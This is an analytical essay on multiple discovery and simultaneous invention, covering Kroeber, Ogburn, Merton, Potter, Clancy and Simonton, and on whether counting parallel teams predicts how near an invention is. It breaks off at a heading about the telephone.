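# Using historical cases of near-simultaneous invention to judge how close a transformative technology is

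## What parallel invention is said to show about timing

Multiple discovery, or simultaneous invention, occurs when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Priestley and Scheele both isolated oxygen, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Historians and sociologists have collected such cases for more than a century, mostly to determine how much the individual inventor matters. Forecasters use the same history to judge how soon a technology will arrive. When several teams are working on one technology and each seems to lack only the last step, observers often conclude that the technology must be close. People have reasoned this way about fusion power, driverless cars and artificial intelligence.

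A *multiple* is an invention or discovery that two or more people or teams make independently at about the same time. A *singleton* is one that only one person or team is known to have made. Both terms describe finished work, since nobody can call an invention a multiple until at least two people or teams have produced it. While a technology is still unfinished, an observer can see only *parallel effort*, which means several teams working seriously on the same invention at once, whether or not any of them succeeds. The forecaster wants to use parallel effort to estimate *nearness*, the time left until the first version that meets a stated standard. Nearness depends heavily on that standard, because the same teams may be close to building a flying machine that lifts a pilot for a few seconds but still far from building one that carries paying passengers.

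### From Kroeber to Merton

The modern debate began with *The Superorganic* (Kroeber, 1917), an anthropologist's attempt to separate culture from heredity. Kroeber argued that ability occurs at a steady rate in every large population, so differences in what societies invent must come from what each has already accumulated. His evidence was pairs of inventors. Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other, and Cailletet and Pictet liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877, so none of the four was indispensable. He also counted the two expeditions that reached the South Pole in one summer, although a race to a known place is weak evidence about invention.

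Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1865, but biologists ignored them. In 1900 De Vries, Correns and Tschermak rediscovered his principles within weeks of one another. Kroeber also claimed that Mendelian heredity was discovered in 1900 "because it could have been discovered only then", and that without those three men six others would have announced it within a year. Since Mendel had discovered it thirty-five years earlier, the claim holds only if "discovered" means "accepted". In that case, the only measure of the world's readiness for an idea is the date it accepted the idea, and nobody in 1890 could have used that to predict that acceptance was near.

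Five years after Kroeber's essay, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn (1922) reprinted it in *Social Change* to support his thesis that the existing culture, more than necessity, is the mother of invention. People in earlier ages needed a stable food supply and lower infant mortality at least as badly as modern people do, but the need did not produce the means. Once a society has both the boat and the steam engine, somebody will very probably combine them.

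Ogburn and Thomas took their cases largely from histories of science and acknowledged disputed claims, doubtful dates and pairs in which one person's contribution was much fuller than the other's. Some entries describe discoveries made in the same year, such as the four observers who found sunspots in 1611. Others have dates that are far apart. The achromatic lens is dated 1729 and 1758, and a theorem on the hexagon is listed under Pascal in 1639 and Bessel in 1820. The incandescent lamp entry gives the dates 1838 and 1846 and omits both Edison and Swan. The flying machine entry pairs Wright with Samuel Langley, whose machines from the listed years carried no pilot. An entry may therefore represent two successes in the same year, a rediscovery after a century or more, or an early version that fell well short of the later standard.

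Ogburn was more careful about timing than many who have since used his list. He asked why the airplane came when it did and not ten years earlier. He could name one prerequisite (something without which the invention cannot work), a light and powerful engine, and he said there were many others. He concluded that it was difficult to describe the conditions fully enough to determine at all closely when an invention is due.

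The sociologist Robert Merton gave the theory its strongest form. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he observed that the theory of multiple discovery had itself been discovered several times. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had all stated it, and Francis Bacon had set down its main ingredients some 350 years before. Merton held that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

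Merton's earlier 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, drew on an inventory of more than 260 cases, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Multiple Discovery in Science*. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes the paper's central hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons. Many of Henry Cavendish's results were unknown to others when he died, and later scientists made the same discoveries. Merton thought singletons, rather than multiples, needed a special explanation. He still gave genius a role, arguing that one great scientist does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, who would between them have reached the same results.

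### Inevitability, sequence and timing

This literature conflates three claims. The inevitability claim is that an invention would have come without the person who made it. The sequence claim is that inventions come in a set order, each helping to make the next possible. The timing claim is that parallel effort shows an invention is near. A forecaster who wants a date needs the timing claim, but the catalogues of near-simultaneous inventions were not compiled to test it.

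The writer Kevin Kelly (2009) argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that technological development is inevitable and follows a sequence. He concedes that proof would require running history again, and offers three kinds of evidence instead. First, some measured trends in technology hold steady despite attempts to change them, such as Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip. Second, societies on separate continents developed technologies in much the same order. Third, he says, most inventions have had more than one independent inventor.

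On this account, the concept of an invention is inevitable but its particular form is not. Kelly cites a history of the electric light by Robert Friedel and Paul Israel that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. He argues that somebody was going to make an incandescent bulb, but that it didn't need a filament of carbonized bamboo. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens any forecast built on the argument. The more abstractly an invention is described, the easier it is to find several people who made it, and the less the description helps to date a version that meets a particular standard. For example, inventors produced electric light from a hot filament decades before anyone could light a house with it.

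Kelly's evidence about sequence comes from the archaeologist John Troeng, who catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia and Australia (counted as one region). People in the Americas also developed 22 of them. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found correlations of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four. Pottery always came before metalwork, and rock art before sewing, though neither order has an obvious mechanical cause. The selection favours this result somewhat, because an innovation had to recur in three regions to enter the catalogue. Such a catalogue can miss cases like the wheel, which people in the Americas put on toys but never on carts.

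Two societies can make the same inventions in exactly the same order and still reach a given one a thousand years apart. By Kelly's own account, West African smiths made steel centuries before the Chinese did, and China had paper money centuries before Europe. A forecaster who accepts the sequence claim can use it to identify which inventions probably come before the one in question and look for those still missing, but can't use it to estimate how long any of them will take.

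The step from inevitability to timing fails for a related reason, and a small calculation makes it plain. Suppose that *n* teams work independently and that each has the same probability *p* of succeeding in any given year. The probability that at least one of them succeeds within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

For any *p* above zero, the chance of success approaches certainty as *T* grows. The invention is then inevitable in the sense Kroeber and Ogburn meant, and no single team is necessary. With five teams working for ten years, success is almost certain (above 99 percent) if *p* is 10 percent, but the chance is about 40 percent if *p* is 1 percent. If a prerequisite is missing, *p* is zero until it is supplied, and adding teams helps only if one of them supplies it. An observer who sees five serious teams at work may not be able to tell which of these three situations they are in.

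Multiples carry some information about *p*. Where independent inventors finished within months of one another, *p* was probably high when they finished, because at 1 percent a year a second success so soon after the first would be unlikely. But the same teams or their predecessors may have worked for decades while *p* was close to zero, until somebody supplied the last missing piece. A forecaster needs to know how long it takes to get from teams visibly at work to the first success, which the list of 148 does not record. The interval between Priestley and Scheele, for example, is the time between two finished discoveries. Rivalry can also shorten the interval between finishers. Kroeber recounts that Darwin had held his theory for twenty years when Wallace's statement of the same idea prompted him to publish.

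Merton wrote that reviews of multiples usually cover only the scientists who made the discovery, and that "we usually do not know how many others were at work" on the problem without solving it. So nobody knows how many scientists, of what competence, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He raised this point against research funders who wanted to eliminate duplicated work, since a discovery may no longer be inevitable in a given period if funders cut the number of teams far enough. Parallel effort can thus help bring about an invention as well as indicate that it is due. Both effects favour the timing claim, but how strongly depends on how many teams failed, which Merton said we usually don't know.

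### Allport's criticism

Almost as soon as Ogburn's list of duplicated inventions appeared, the social psychologist Floyd Allport complained that it had no list of unduplicated ones to set beside it. His review, titled *Social Change* like Ogburn's book, praised Ogburn's account of how culture accumulates but rejected his account of causes (Allport, 1924). In Allport's view, culture is a description of what people have done, and only people act. An invention needs somebody able to conceive it, even when several people conceive it at once. Allport therefore held that inventions were "not so inevitable" as Ogburn maintained.

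Parts of the review have aged badly, especially its confident statements about inherited differences in intelligence between peoples, but its point about the list does not depend on those parts. The significance of 148 multiples depends on whether the same histories contain 50 singletons or 5,000.

Ogburn acknowledged in his book that one could compile a striking list of inventions made only once, but he thought it would mean little. He argued that once an invention is widely known, nobody has reason to make it again, so having only one inventor does not show that no one else could have made it. Kelly adds that some people drop a problem when they see others working on it. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for instance, wrote that he abandoned a line of questions when he saw other authors pursuing it.

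The reply is fair, but it makes the inevitability thesis very hard to refute, since multiples count in its favour and singletons do not count against it. Merton's phrase "in principle" has the same effect. Allport was right to want a comparison, though the list he asked for would help test inevitability much more than timing. Singletons and multiples are both inventions that somebody made, so testing whether parallel effort shows that an invention is near would also require cases in which several teams tried and went a long time without success.

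### The timing claim as a ratio

Probability theory has a standard way to express how much a sign is worth. One compares how often the sign appears when the hypothesis is true with how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. For the timing claim the comparison is

P(parallel effort | near) / P(parallel effort | far)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing several serious teams at work if the technology is near, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is far off. Neither probability is meaningful until "near" has a number. It could mean that a version meeting the stated standard will arrive within ten years, with "far off" covering everything later, including never. If the ratio is well above one, seeing several teams at work should make a forecaster more confident that the technology is near. A ratio of one gives no reason to change the forecast, however impressive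 the teams are.

Having several teams at work on a technology is evidence that it is close only if distant technologies have several teams less often. Suppose nine in ten technologies within a decade of success have several teams working on them. If nine in ten comparable technologies that are still thirty years away also have several teams, the ratio of the two rates is one, and the presence of several teams doesn't support the timing claim. If only one in ten of the distant technologies has several teams, the ratio is nine, and their presence favors the view that the technology is close.

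The catalogues of multiples provide evidence only for the upper term, and only roughly, because each entry starts from a successful invention and works back to its inventors. Estimating the lower term requires cases in which teams tried and failed. These include technologies that never arrived and the early years of technologies that did. An invention that took forty years of effort was far off for the first thirty, so if several teams were working on it then, those years belong in the lower term. Any success with a long prehistory can therefore supply evidence for both terms.

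Even writers who argued for inevitability described failures of this kind. Ogburn remarks that early medicine was powerless against many diseases despite deliberate effort. Merton studied the search for a way to determine longitude at sea. Urgent demand drew many seventeenth-century scientists to this practical problem well before the means to solve it existed. *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains that a solution based on the moon's motion had to wait for Newton's mechanics, and even then it was limited by the accuracy of astronomical measurement.

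Several teams may pursue a technology at once because a new component has just made it feasible, and parallel effort is then a good sign that the technology is near. But teams also join in because the potential reward is large, because a government or investors will pay, or because other teams are already working on it. Those reasons apply almost as strongly when the technology is far off, so they raise both terms of the ratio and push it toward one.

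Independence, the degree to which teams reach their results without learning from one another, also matters here. Separate teams may still draw on the same source, as Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population. If five teams become optimistic because of the same published result, their agreement is closer to one judgement than to five.

### Close at the time and close in retrospect

The number of teams that seem close to an invention depends heavily on the stage at which one counts them. The inventor Danny Hillis described invention to Kelly as a funnel. Tens of thousands of people may conceive of the same invention. Fewer than one in ten of them imagine how it might be done, one in ten of those think through the practical details, and one in ten of those get a design to work for very long. Usually only one gets the invention adopted. These figures are a practitioner's rough estimate.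 An observer who counts everyone with the idea will find many people decades before the invention arrives. Counting only working designs is a more demanding test, but it leaves far fewer teams to count and perhaps gives much less warning.

Hindsight alters the count in another way. Once a successful lamp exists, a historian can pick out the 23 people who had worked on the same principle. Their contemporaries saw those 23 among many others who were improving gas lamps and arc lights, and did not know which approach would succeed. The last obstacle also looks smaller to the historian, who already knows how it was overcome.

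Some inventors who were close to success gave no outward sign of it. An observer of naturalists in 1857 would have had little reason to expect a theory of natural selection the following year, since Darwin had kept his largely private and Wallace was collecting specimens in the Malay islands. Konrad Zuse had a working binary computer in Germany in 1941, and by Kelly's account it went unnoticed in Britain and the United States for decades. Any catalogue of multiples would include these cases, but a forecaster at the time could have seen almost none of the parallel effort.

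Even in hindsight, people can disagree about who was close to a discovery. Kelly suggests that if Darwin and Wallace had both died early, someone else, perhaps Lamarck, would have found natural selection. Kroeber instead describes Lamarck as a brilliant evolutionist who came too early for the idea to occur to him. Both writers believe in inevitability, yet they disagree about whether the theory was possible in Lamarck's time, even with the whole historical record available. An observer living then had little hope of judging when it would become possible.

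A fair test of the timing claim must therefore use what people could have known before the outcome: which teams were working on the problem, what they had demonstrated, which obstacles they acknowledged and what dates they gave. Such evidence is harder to find for teams that failed. Kelly notes a similar problem with unpublished discoveries, since only the notebooks of the great are examined carefully.

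## How common parallel invention is, and how long possible inventions wait

Allport complained that Ogburn listed multiples but not singletons. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, avoided that fault in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by choosing his inventions first and then looking for rival inventors. He used the roughly 190 entries from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found that other people had worked on or described 105 of them (55 percent). For 72 (38 percent), he found more than one attempt that worked or came close to working.

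The larger figure includes people who never built anything. Julius Lilienfeld patented a device much like the transistor in 1926, and Bell Labs came across his patent when it filed its own in 1948. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have made a working one with the materials of his day, but Potter counts the transistor as a multiple because the mechanism was plausible. Potter also counts serious attempts that failed or proved impractical, provided the approach was sound. Wilhelm Ostwald, for example, tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, and Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later succeeded with the same method. The 72 cases meet a stricter test. They include the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented in the 1930s. Potter also cites stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered without knowing of one another.

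Potter tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber, which Hancock apparently developed only after obtaining and studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. In other cases Potter could not establish who knew what, and he generally believed historians who called two efforts independent. If historians use that label too readily, his rates are too high.

The rate of parallel effort changed little between 1800 and 1970 and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. Successes and near-successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century. However, the sample averages only about 11 inventions per decade, so a moderate change in the rate could easily go unnoticed.

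Potter also set no limit on the time between one effort and the next. More than 30 people in England and Scotland tried to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first ran his. Francisco Salvá proposed a battery-powered telegraph in 1804, and two other inventors had built electric telegraphs by 1816, but Samuel Morse did not start work until 1832. Both inventions count as multiples, yet an observer who saw several people building reapers in the 1790s and concluded that a practical one was close would have been wrong by decades. The 55 percent therefore overestimates how often several teams are at work in the last ten years before a success. A lack of visible rivals is also weak evidence that an invention is far off, since Potter found no parallel effort for 85 of the 190 inventions he studied.

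### Rates in ordinary science and in patents

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to cover all the work in a field, famous or not. These studies report much lower rates of independent discovery.

Hagstrom (1974) reported a 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. Clancy assumes that the respondents were on average halfway through their projects and doubles the figure to about 2.5 percent of projects. In the same survey, 63 percent said they had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers. The two answers are compatible, because a scientist who runs a 2.5 percent risk on each project has a 63 percent chance of being beaten at least once in about forty projects.

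Hill and Stein (2020) had better data, from the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive where structural biologists deposit their models of proteins' three-dimensional shapes, usually before they publish. The deposits normally stay confidential until publication, so the archive records teams that finished the same work without having seen each other's results. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discovery, counting closely related proteins as well as identical ones.

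Other methods give a wider range. Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers kept using. They found 3,488 such words, and 197 of them (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, and Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is more accurate. Bikard (2020) looked for pairs of papers that other scientists often cite together in the same parenthesis, and found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million biomedical papers. That is only a few hundredths of a percent, but the method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations, and Clancy could not tell how many papers do. The method also depends on scientists' willingness to share credit among teams, which Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge does not extend to technological inventions.

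The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent, and when two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) counted 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets about 0.02 percent. Potter quotes this as a yearly rate, but it is a share of applications. The figure is better read as a minimum, because an interference required both inventors to apply and one of them to press a claim, so the count leaves out everyone who gave up after seeing that a rival was ahead.

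### Why important inventions have more inventors

Potter's 38 percent is about thirteen times the rate for proteins. He suspects that much of the difference comes from his choice of famous inventions, which mostly solved important problems and so attracted more people. Clancy's sources support him. Hill and Stein used only information that was available before anyone started on a protein, such as whether it occurs in humans, to predict how many citations its structure would earn. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. The prediction is valuable because actual citations could be misleading here, since two teams publishing the same result may draw attention to it. (The actual citations do point the same way. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26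 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest.)

Structural biologists already have a method that works on many proteins, so extra teams working on a popular protein will probably solve its structure sooner. But important problems also attract teams when a prerequisite is still missing, so importance raises both terms of the likelihood ratio.

The figures also cover different lengths of time, which explains some of the gap. The scientific studies mostly count duplication within a year or within the life of one project, while Potter's inventors may be decades apart. If a second discoverer has a 2 to 3 percent chance of appearing each year, the chance over twenty years is 33 to 46 percent. Potter's 38 percent falls inside that range, so he might have found a similar figure even if important inventions were no more likely than others to have rivals in any given year. The comparison is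 rough, because people usually stop working on a problem once somebody has solved it, and because Potter also counted near-successes.

Clancy uses the same arithmetic to ask what would happen if a discoverer had dropped the idea. If somebody else has a probability *r* of finding it each year, the chance that it remains unfound after twenty years is

(1 − *r*)^20

If the chance of rediscovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, 54 to 67 percent of ideas would remain unfound after 20 years, compared with 12 percent of ideas at 10 percent a year. If the 2 to 3 percent is instead the risk of being beaten during a two-year project, the yearly chance is about half as large, and the share left unfound rises to between 74 and 82 percent. An idea has an even chance of rediscovery within about seven years at 10 percent a year, and within about 27 years at 2.5 percent.

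Clancy uses the 10 percent to illustrate how an important idea might differ from an ordinary one, and no study he cites measured it. He also acknowledges that the yearly chance could rise as knowledge accumulates around the missing idea, or fall as the field moves on.

Clancy tried to measure rediscovery directly from patent records. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) found that examiners had used about 14 percent of a large sample of patents to reject a later application as not new. Many applicants get past such a rejection by narrowing their claims, and Clancy estimates from other data that at most 57 percent of the rejections ended the application. That gives about 8 percent of patents reinvented over a decade, or 0.8 percent a year. He puts little weight on this estimate because some of the applicants had probably adapted a patent they knew about, while some inventors who could have reinvented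 something searched the records first and never applied.

Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Potter replies that his list includes some inventions of this kind and still has a high rate of multiples. He calls this weak evidence because he did not separate them from inventions that everyone already wanted.

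### Multiples as a product of chance

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model in which multiples arise with no special readiness in the culture at all. Imagine that a thousand scientists each hit on one of a thousand ideas at random, without knowing what the others are doing. The average is one discoverer per idea, but chance distributes the discoverers unevenly. If the average is *m*, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly *k* people find a given idea:

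P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!

If ideas have an average of one discoverer each, nobody finds 37 percent of them, one person finds another 37 percent, and two or more people find the remaining 26 percent. Historians see only the 63 percent that somebody found, and 42 percent of those are multiples. Multiples would therefore be common even in a world that missed more than a third of its available ideas.

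The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model on the collections of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas, and reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all of the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had. He concluded in 1978 that total failures must be common and that the course of science and technology is largely indeterminate. In 1979 he compared three explanations (the spirit of the times, individual genius, and chance) using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance had the most support, followed by the spirit of the times. In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (2018), he states that multiples cannot be evidence that social and cultural conditions determine discovery.

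His estimate of failures is extrapolated, however. The old catalogues list only discoveries with two or more discoverers, so he has to use a model to infer how many ideas had one discoverer and how many had none. Nobody can check the second number, because an idea that nobody found leaves no record. Two models can fit the same catalogue and give different estimates of how many ideas are missing from it.

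The average number of discoverers per idea also has to differ greatly between data sets. It must be about 0.9 to produce Potter's 38 percent, which implies that 41 percent of possible inventions go unfound. It must be about 0.06 to produce the 2.9 percent for proteins, which would imply that 94 percent of the structures within reach go unsolved. The second conclusion is hard to believe. Structural biologists can see which proteins others have published and choose different ones, while the model assumes that they choose blindly.

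If some ideas attract far more searchers than others, using a single average for all of them will give the wrong distribution. The table compares the Poisson model with one in which the expected number of discoverers varies between ideas, following an exponential distribution. Both models average one discoverer per idea.

| Discoverers of an idea | Same expected number for every idea (Poisson) | Expected number varies between ideas |
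|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 3.1% |

When the expected number of discoverers varies from idea to idea, more ideas go unfound, but ideas with five or more discoverers are about eight times as common. Half of the ideas that somebody finds are then multiples. A long tail like this, with a few discoveries having very many discoverers, would suggest that the Poisson model is wrong.

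Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found such a tail in all four datasets they examined: Merton's 264 multiples, a later collection of 1,434 by Simonton, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they identified from citations. A long-tailed curve fitted each dataset better than the Poisson curve.

Li and colleagues reject the Poisson model partly on the basis of the same Merton data that Simonton thought it fitted well. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because discoveries with two or three discoverers make up most of any such collection. A model that fits those well can account for nearly all the variation and still fail badly on the few discoveries with six or seven.

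The historical collections also have a bias that would make the tail look longer. Simonton suspected that they miss many multiples, especially those with few contributors, and historians are more likely to notice a discovery made by seven people than one made by two. The protein data are more persuasive because historians did not choose the cases, and because Hill and Stein had already found that a few proteins attract far more teams than the rest. But Li and colleagues grouped proteins that were more than 50 percent similar, so some groups may contain teams working on related problems rather than the same one.

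### Whether citations can identify multiples

The citation data would be the most useful of the four if the method worked, since it could search the whole scientific literature without anyone reading it case by case. It relies on the disruption index, a measure of whether later scientists cite a paper in place of the work it was built on. For a given paper, *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only the references. The index is

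*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later scientists mostly cite the new paper without also citing its references. Li and colleagues argue that such a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as Watson and Crick's double helix displaced Pauling and Corey's incorrect triple helix. They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and grouped those that had the same most-cited reference. They consider papers that displace the same predecessor to be independent solutions to the same problem, and therefore multiples.

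As evidence, they show that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for papers paired at random. Random pairs are a weak baseline, because scientists mostly cite work in their own field. The test also compares each paper with its reference, whereas the claim is about two papers that share a reference. Two molecular biology papers could build on the same earlier paper and still answer different questions.

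The grouping rule also does not require the papers to be close in time. Li and colleagues' examples of displacement include Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaotic flow, whose most-cited reference dates from 1916, and a 1998 paper on social networks that displaced one from 1967. Two papers could displace the same predecessor thirty years apart, and the first might well have influenced the second.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a more serious problem. Simultaneous discoverers often cite each other, and a single such citation can sharply lower a paper's score. When one paper cites the other, later papers that cite both seem to be relying on older work. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and cited each other in the same issue of a journal. Those citations lowered one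 paper's score from 0.085 to −0.11 and the other's from 0.80 to −0.64, among the lowest of all papers. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 because he cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the same idea independently. The threshold of 0.2 would therefore exclude all three papers. The index tends to miss multiples that the discoverers themselves acknowledged, which are the cases with the strongest evidence.

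Kim and colleagues instead trained a model on the citation network to give each paper two sets of coordinates, one for the work it drew on and one for the work that later drew on it. Two papers that later scientists use in the same way should have similar coordinates of the second kind. In a collection of physics journals, they picked out papers published in the same year whose coordinates were closest, and checked the 80 that had more than 300 citations. They counted 64 of these as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of the 64 the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. That left 34 of the 80, or 43 percent, as independent multiples. So even though this method compares the two papers directly and requires them to appear in the same year, most of the highly cited cases it picked out were not independent multiples. Li and colleagues' looser method has no comparable check,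 so their citation data add little to what the protein data already show about the long tail.

Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. They cannot establish this from a set of successful papers, for the reason Allport gave about Ogburn's list. They also concede that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect the timing of breakthroughs, which is what mostly interests a forecaster.

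### How long inventions wait

Counts of multiples include only finished inventions, so they provide little information about the *waiting time*, the years between when an invention became possible and when somebody made it. The chance model makes a prediction about this time. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), an essay on mathematical proofs, measures the wait from when researchers first conceive of a theorem as a conjecture, and treats each proof as arriving at random after that. It assumes that researchers work in isolation, which was more realistic before e-mail and during the Cold War.

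If proofs of a conjecture arrive at a constant rate, the average wait for the first proof is the same as the average gap between the first and the second. If that average is 40 years, the chance of a second proof within a year of the first is only 2.5 percent. Two proofs in the same year after a long wait therefore suggest that the rate had recently risen, unless one solver influenced the other. The number of years people have already spent on the problem doesn't help a forecaster detect that rise as it happens, because at a constant rate the expected remaining wait is always the same.

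Scientists sometimes leave an idea alone for decades even when it is within their reach. The best evidence comes from periods when politics kept scientists apart. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) on the First World War, when the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. The two sides' research topics grew less similar each year until the war ended. If the next discoveries had been obvious to everyone, both sides should have continued to make the same ones separately.

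The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe whole areas that Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed in Moscow. American mathematicians worked on these areas much less than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on problems of that kind. Both episodes show that able people can go a long time without finding what others have found. They do not show how long such people would have taken to find the most important ideas, which Clancy notes may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway.

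The maser is a good example of an invention with a long wait. It amplifies microwaves by stimulated emission, in which radiation prompts atoms or molecules to emit more radiation of the same kind, and it led to the laser. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily reprints, Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg, who found that the maser's scientific and technical predecessors had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Einstein had described stimulated emission in 1917, and Townes's group operated the first maser in 1954. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were working independently on the same idea in Moscow, and they shared a Nobel Prize with Townes in 1964. The maser was thus a multiple as well, but counting teams in the 1930s would have given no warning that it was possible.

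Potter's 2026 study, which opens with the maser, examines how long 166 inventions waited after they first became possible. The date of an invention is usually easy to find, but deciding when it first became possible means judging something that did not happen, and a historian would need years to do that for all 166. Potter instead had an AI model estimate these dates, which let him compare far more inventions than anyone could research closely and at least applied one procedure to all of them.

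The estimates depend on how accurately the model identifies what each invention required. Its training text contains many histories of how successful inventors did it, so it will tend to list the prerequisites of the design that won. If another design could have worked earlier, the true wait was longer than the estimate. The true wait was shorter if the histories leave out some unglamorous requirement, such as a purer metal or a more precise machine tool. The estimate also depends on the standard the invention has to meet.

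Another weakness is that the sample contains only inventions that somebody eventually made. It leaves out, for example, an invention that has been possible since 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet. This matters most for comparisons between periods. Suppose the average wait has always been 30 years, and a historian groups inventions by the date they became possible. Of those that became possible in 1900, nearly all have been made by 2026, after an average wait of about 28 years. Of those that became possible in 1990, only the ones that took less than 36 years are visible, and their average wait is about 14 years. Waiting times would seem to have halved even though the true average had not changed. Any finding that modern inventions wait less than older ones has to allow for this effect before a forecaster can use it.

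### When a delay needs explaining

In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress asks how much of the wait for an invention is normal. He counts the wait only from when the invention is both technically possible and able to find buyers. Technical possibility covers scientific knowledge, components, materials and manufacturing methods. The skyscraper, for instance, needed cheap steel girders. The invention must also work well enough to be useful, so Crawford regards early threshing machines, which broke down too often, as prototypes.

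Even then, somebody has to have the idea, care enough about it to give up other work, find money or help, and try things that fail. Crawford expects this to go faster when more people do research, they communicate quickly, the market is large, and society does not disapprove of the result. He therefore sees nothing strange in a wait of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for one before that. He considers it ordinary that more than fifty years separated Newcomen's steam engine from Watt's, and that more than ten passed between Fleming's discovery of penicillin in a mold and its development into a drug.

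Crawford was once puzzled by how late the bicycle arrived. According to *Inventing the Bicycle*, a summary of his earlier essay, he traced references to four-wheeled human-powered vehicles back to the 1400s, but Karl von Drais did not build a two-wheeled ancestor of the bicycle, with a wooden frame, until 1817. Crawford considered bad roads, competition from horses, economic conditions and the slow improvement of designs as explanations. He now thinks materials, manufacturing and the size of the market explain most of the delay, since a practical bicycle needed precisely machined gears, chains and bearings. This is convincing for the bicycle with pedals and a chain, but less so for Drais's machine, which had neither and which the rider pushed along with his feet. Whether the wait was four centuries or a few decades depends largely on which of the two machines is meant.

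Better history can also show that an invention became possible later than it seemed. Crawford used to wonder why navies did not adopt flag signalling systems until the late 1700s, even though the need was obvious and the technology was only coloured cloth. He changed his mind after reading an essay in which the historian Anton Howes pointed out that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out flags at a distance. Counted from when ships had telescopes, the wait was far shorter than it had seemed.

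Crawford says that he cannot immediately think of a delay his account fails to explain. One of his readers objected that this is a fault, because social context could be used to explain a delay of any length. The objection is strongest for the social factors, since nobody has measured how much disapproval it takes to hold an invention back by ten years. The material requirements are easier to test, because an observer can check, before the invention arrives, whether a light enough engine or a precise enough chain exists. But it is hard to know whether the list of requirements is complete, as Ogburn found with the airplane, and the history of flag signalling suggests that even an obvious requirement can be left off the list for a long time.

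## The telephone and the electric lamp

The telephone and the incandescent lamp are among the best-known cases of near-simultaneous invention, and both reached a workable form between 1876 and 1880. A forecaster who judged nearness by counting inventors would have thought the telephone was further off than it was, because only a handful of people were trying to send speech by wire in the two years before Bell managed it. The same method would have made practical electric lighting seem too close, since inventors had been making electric lamps glow for more than seventy years before anyone could light a street of houses with them.

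### From many telegrams on one wire to speech

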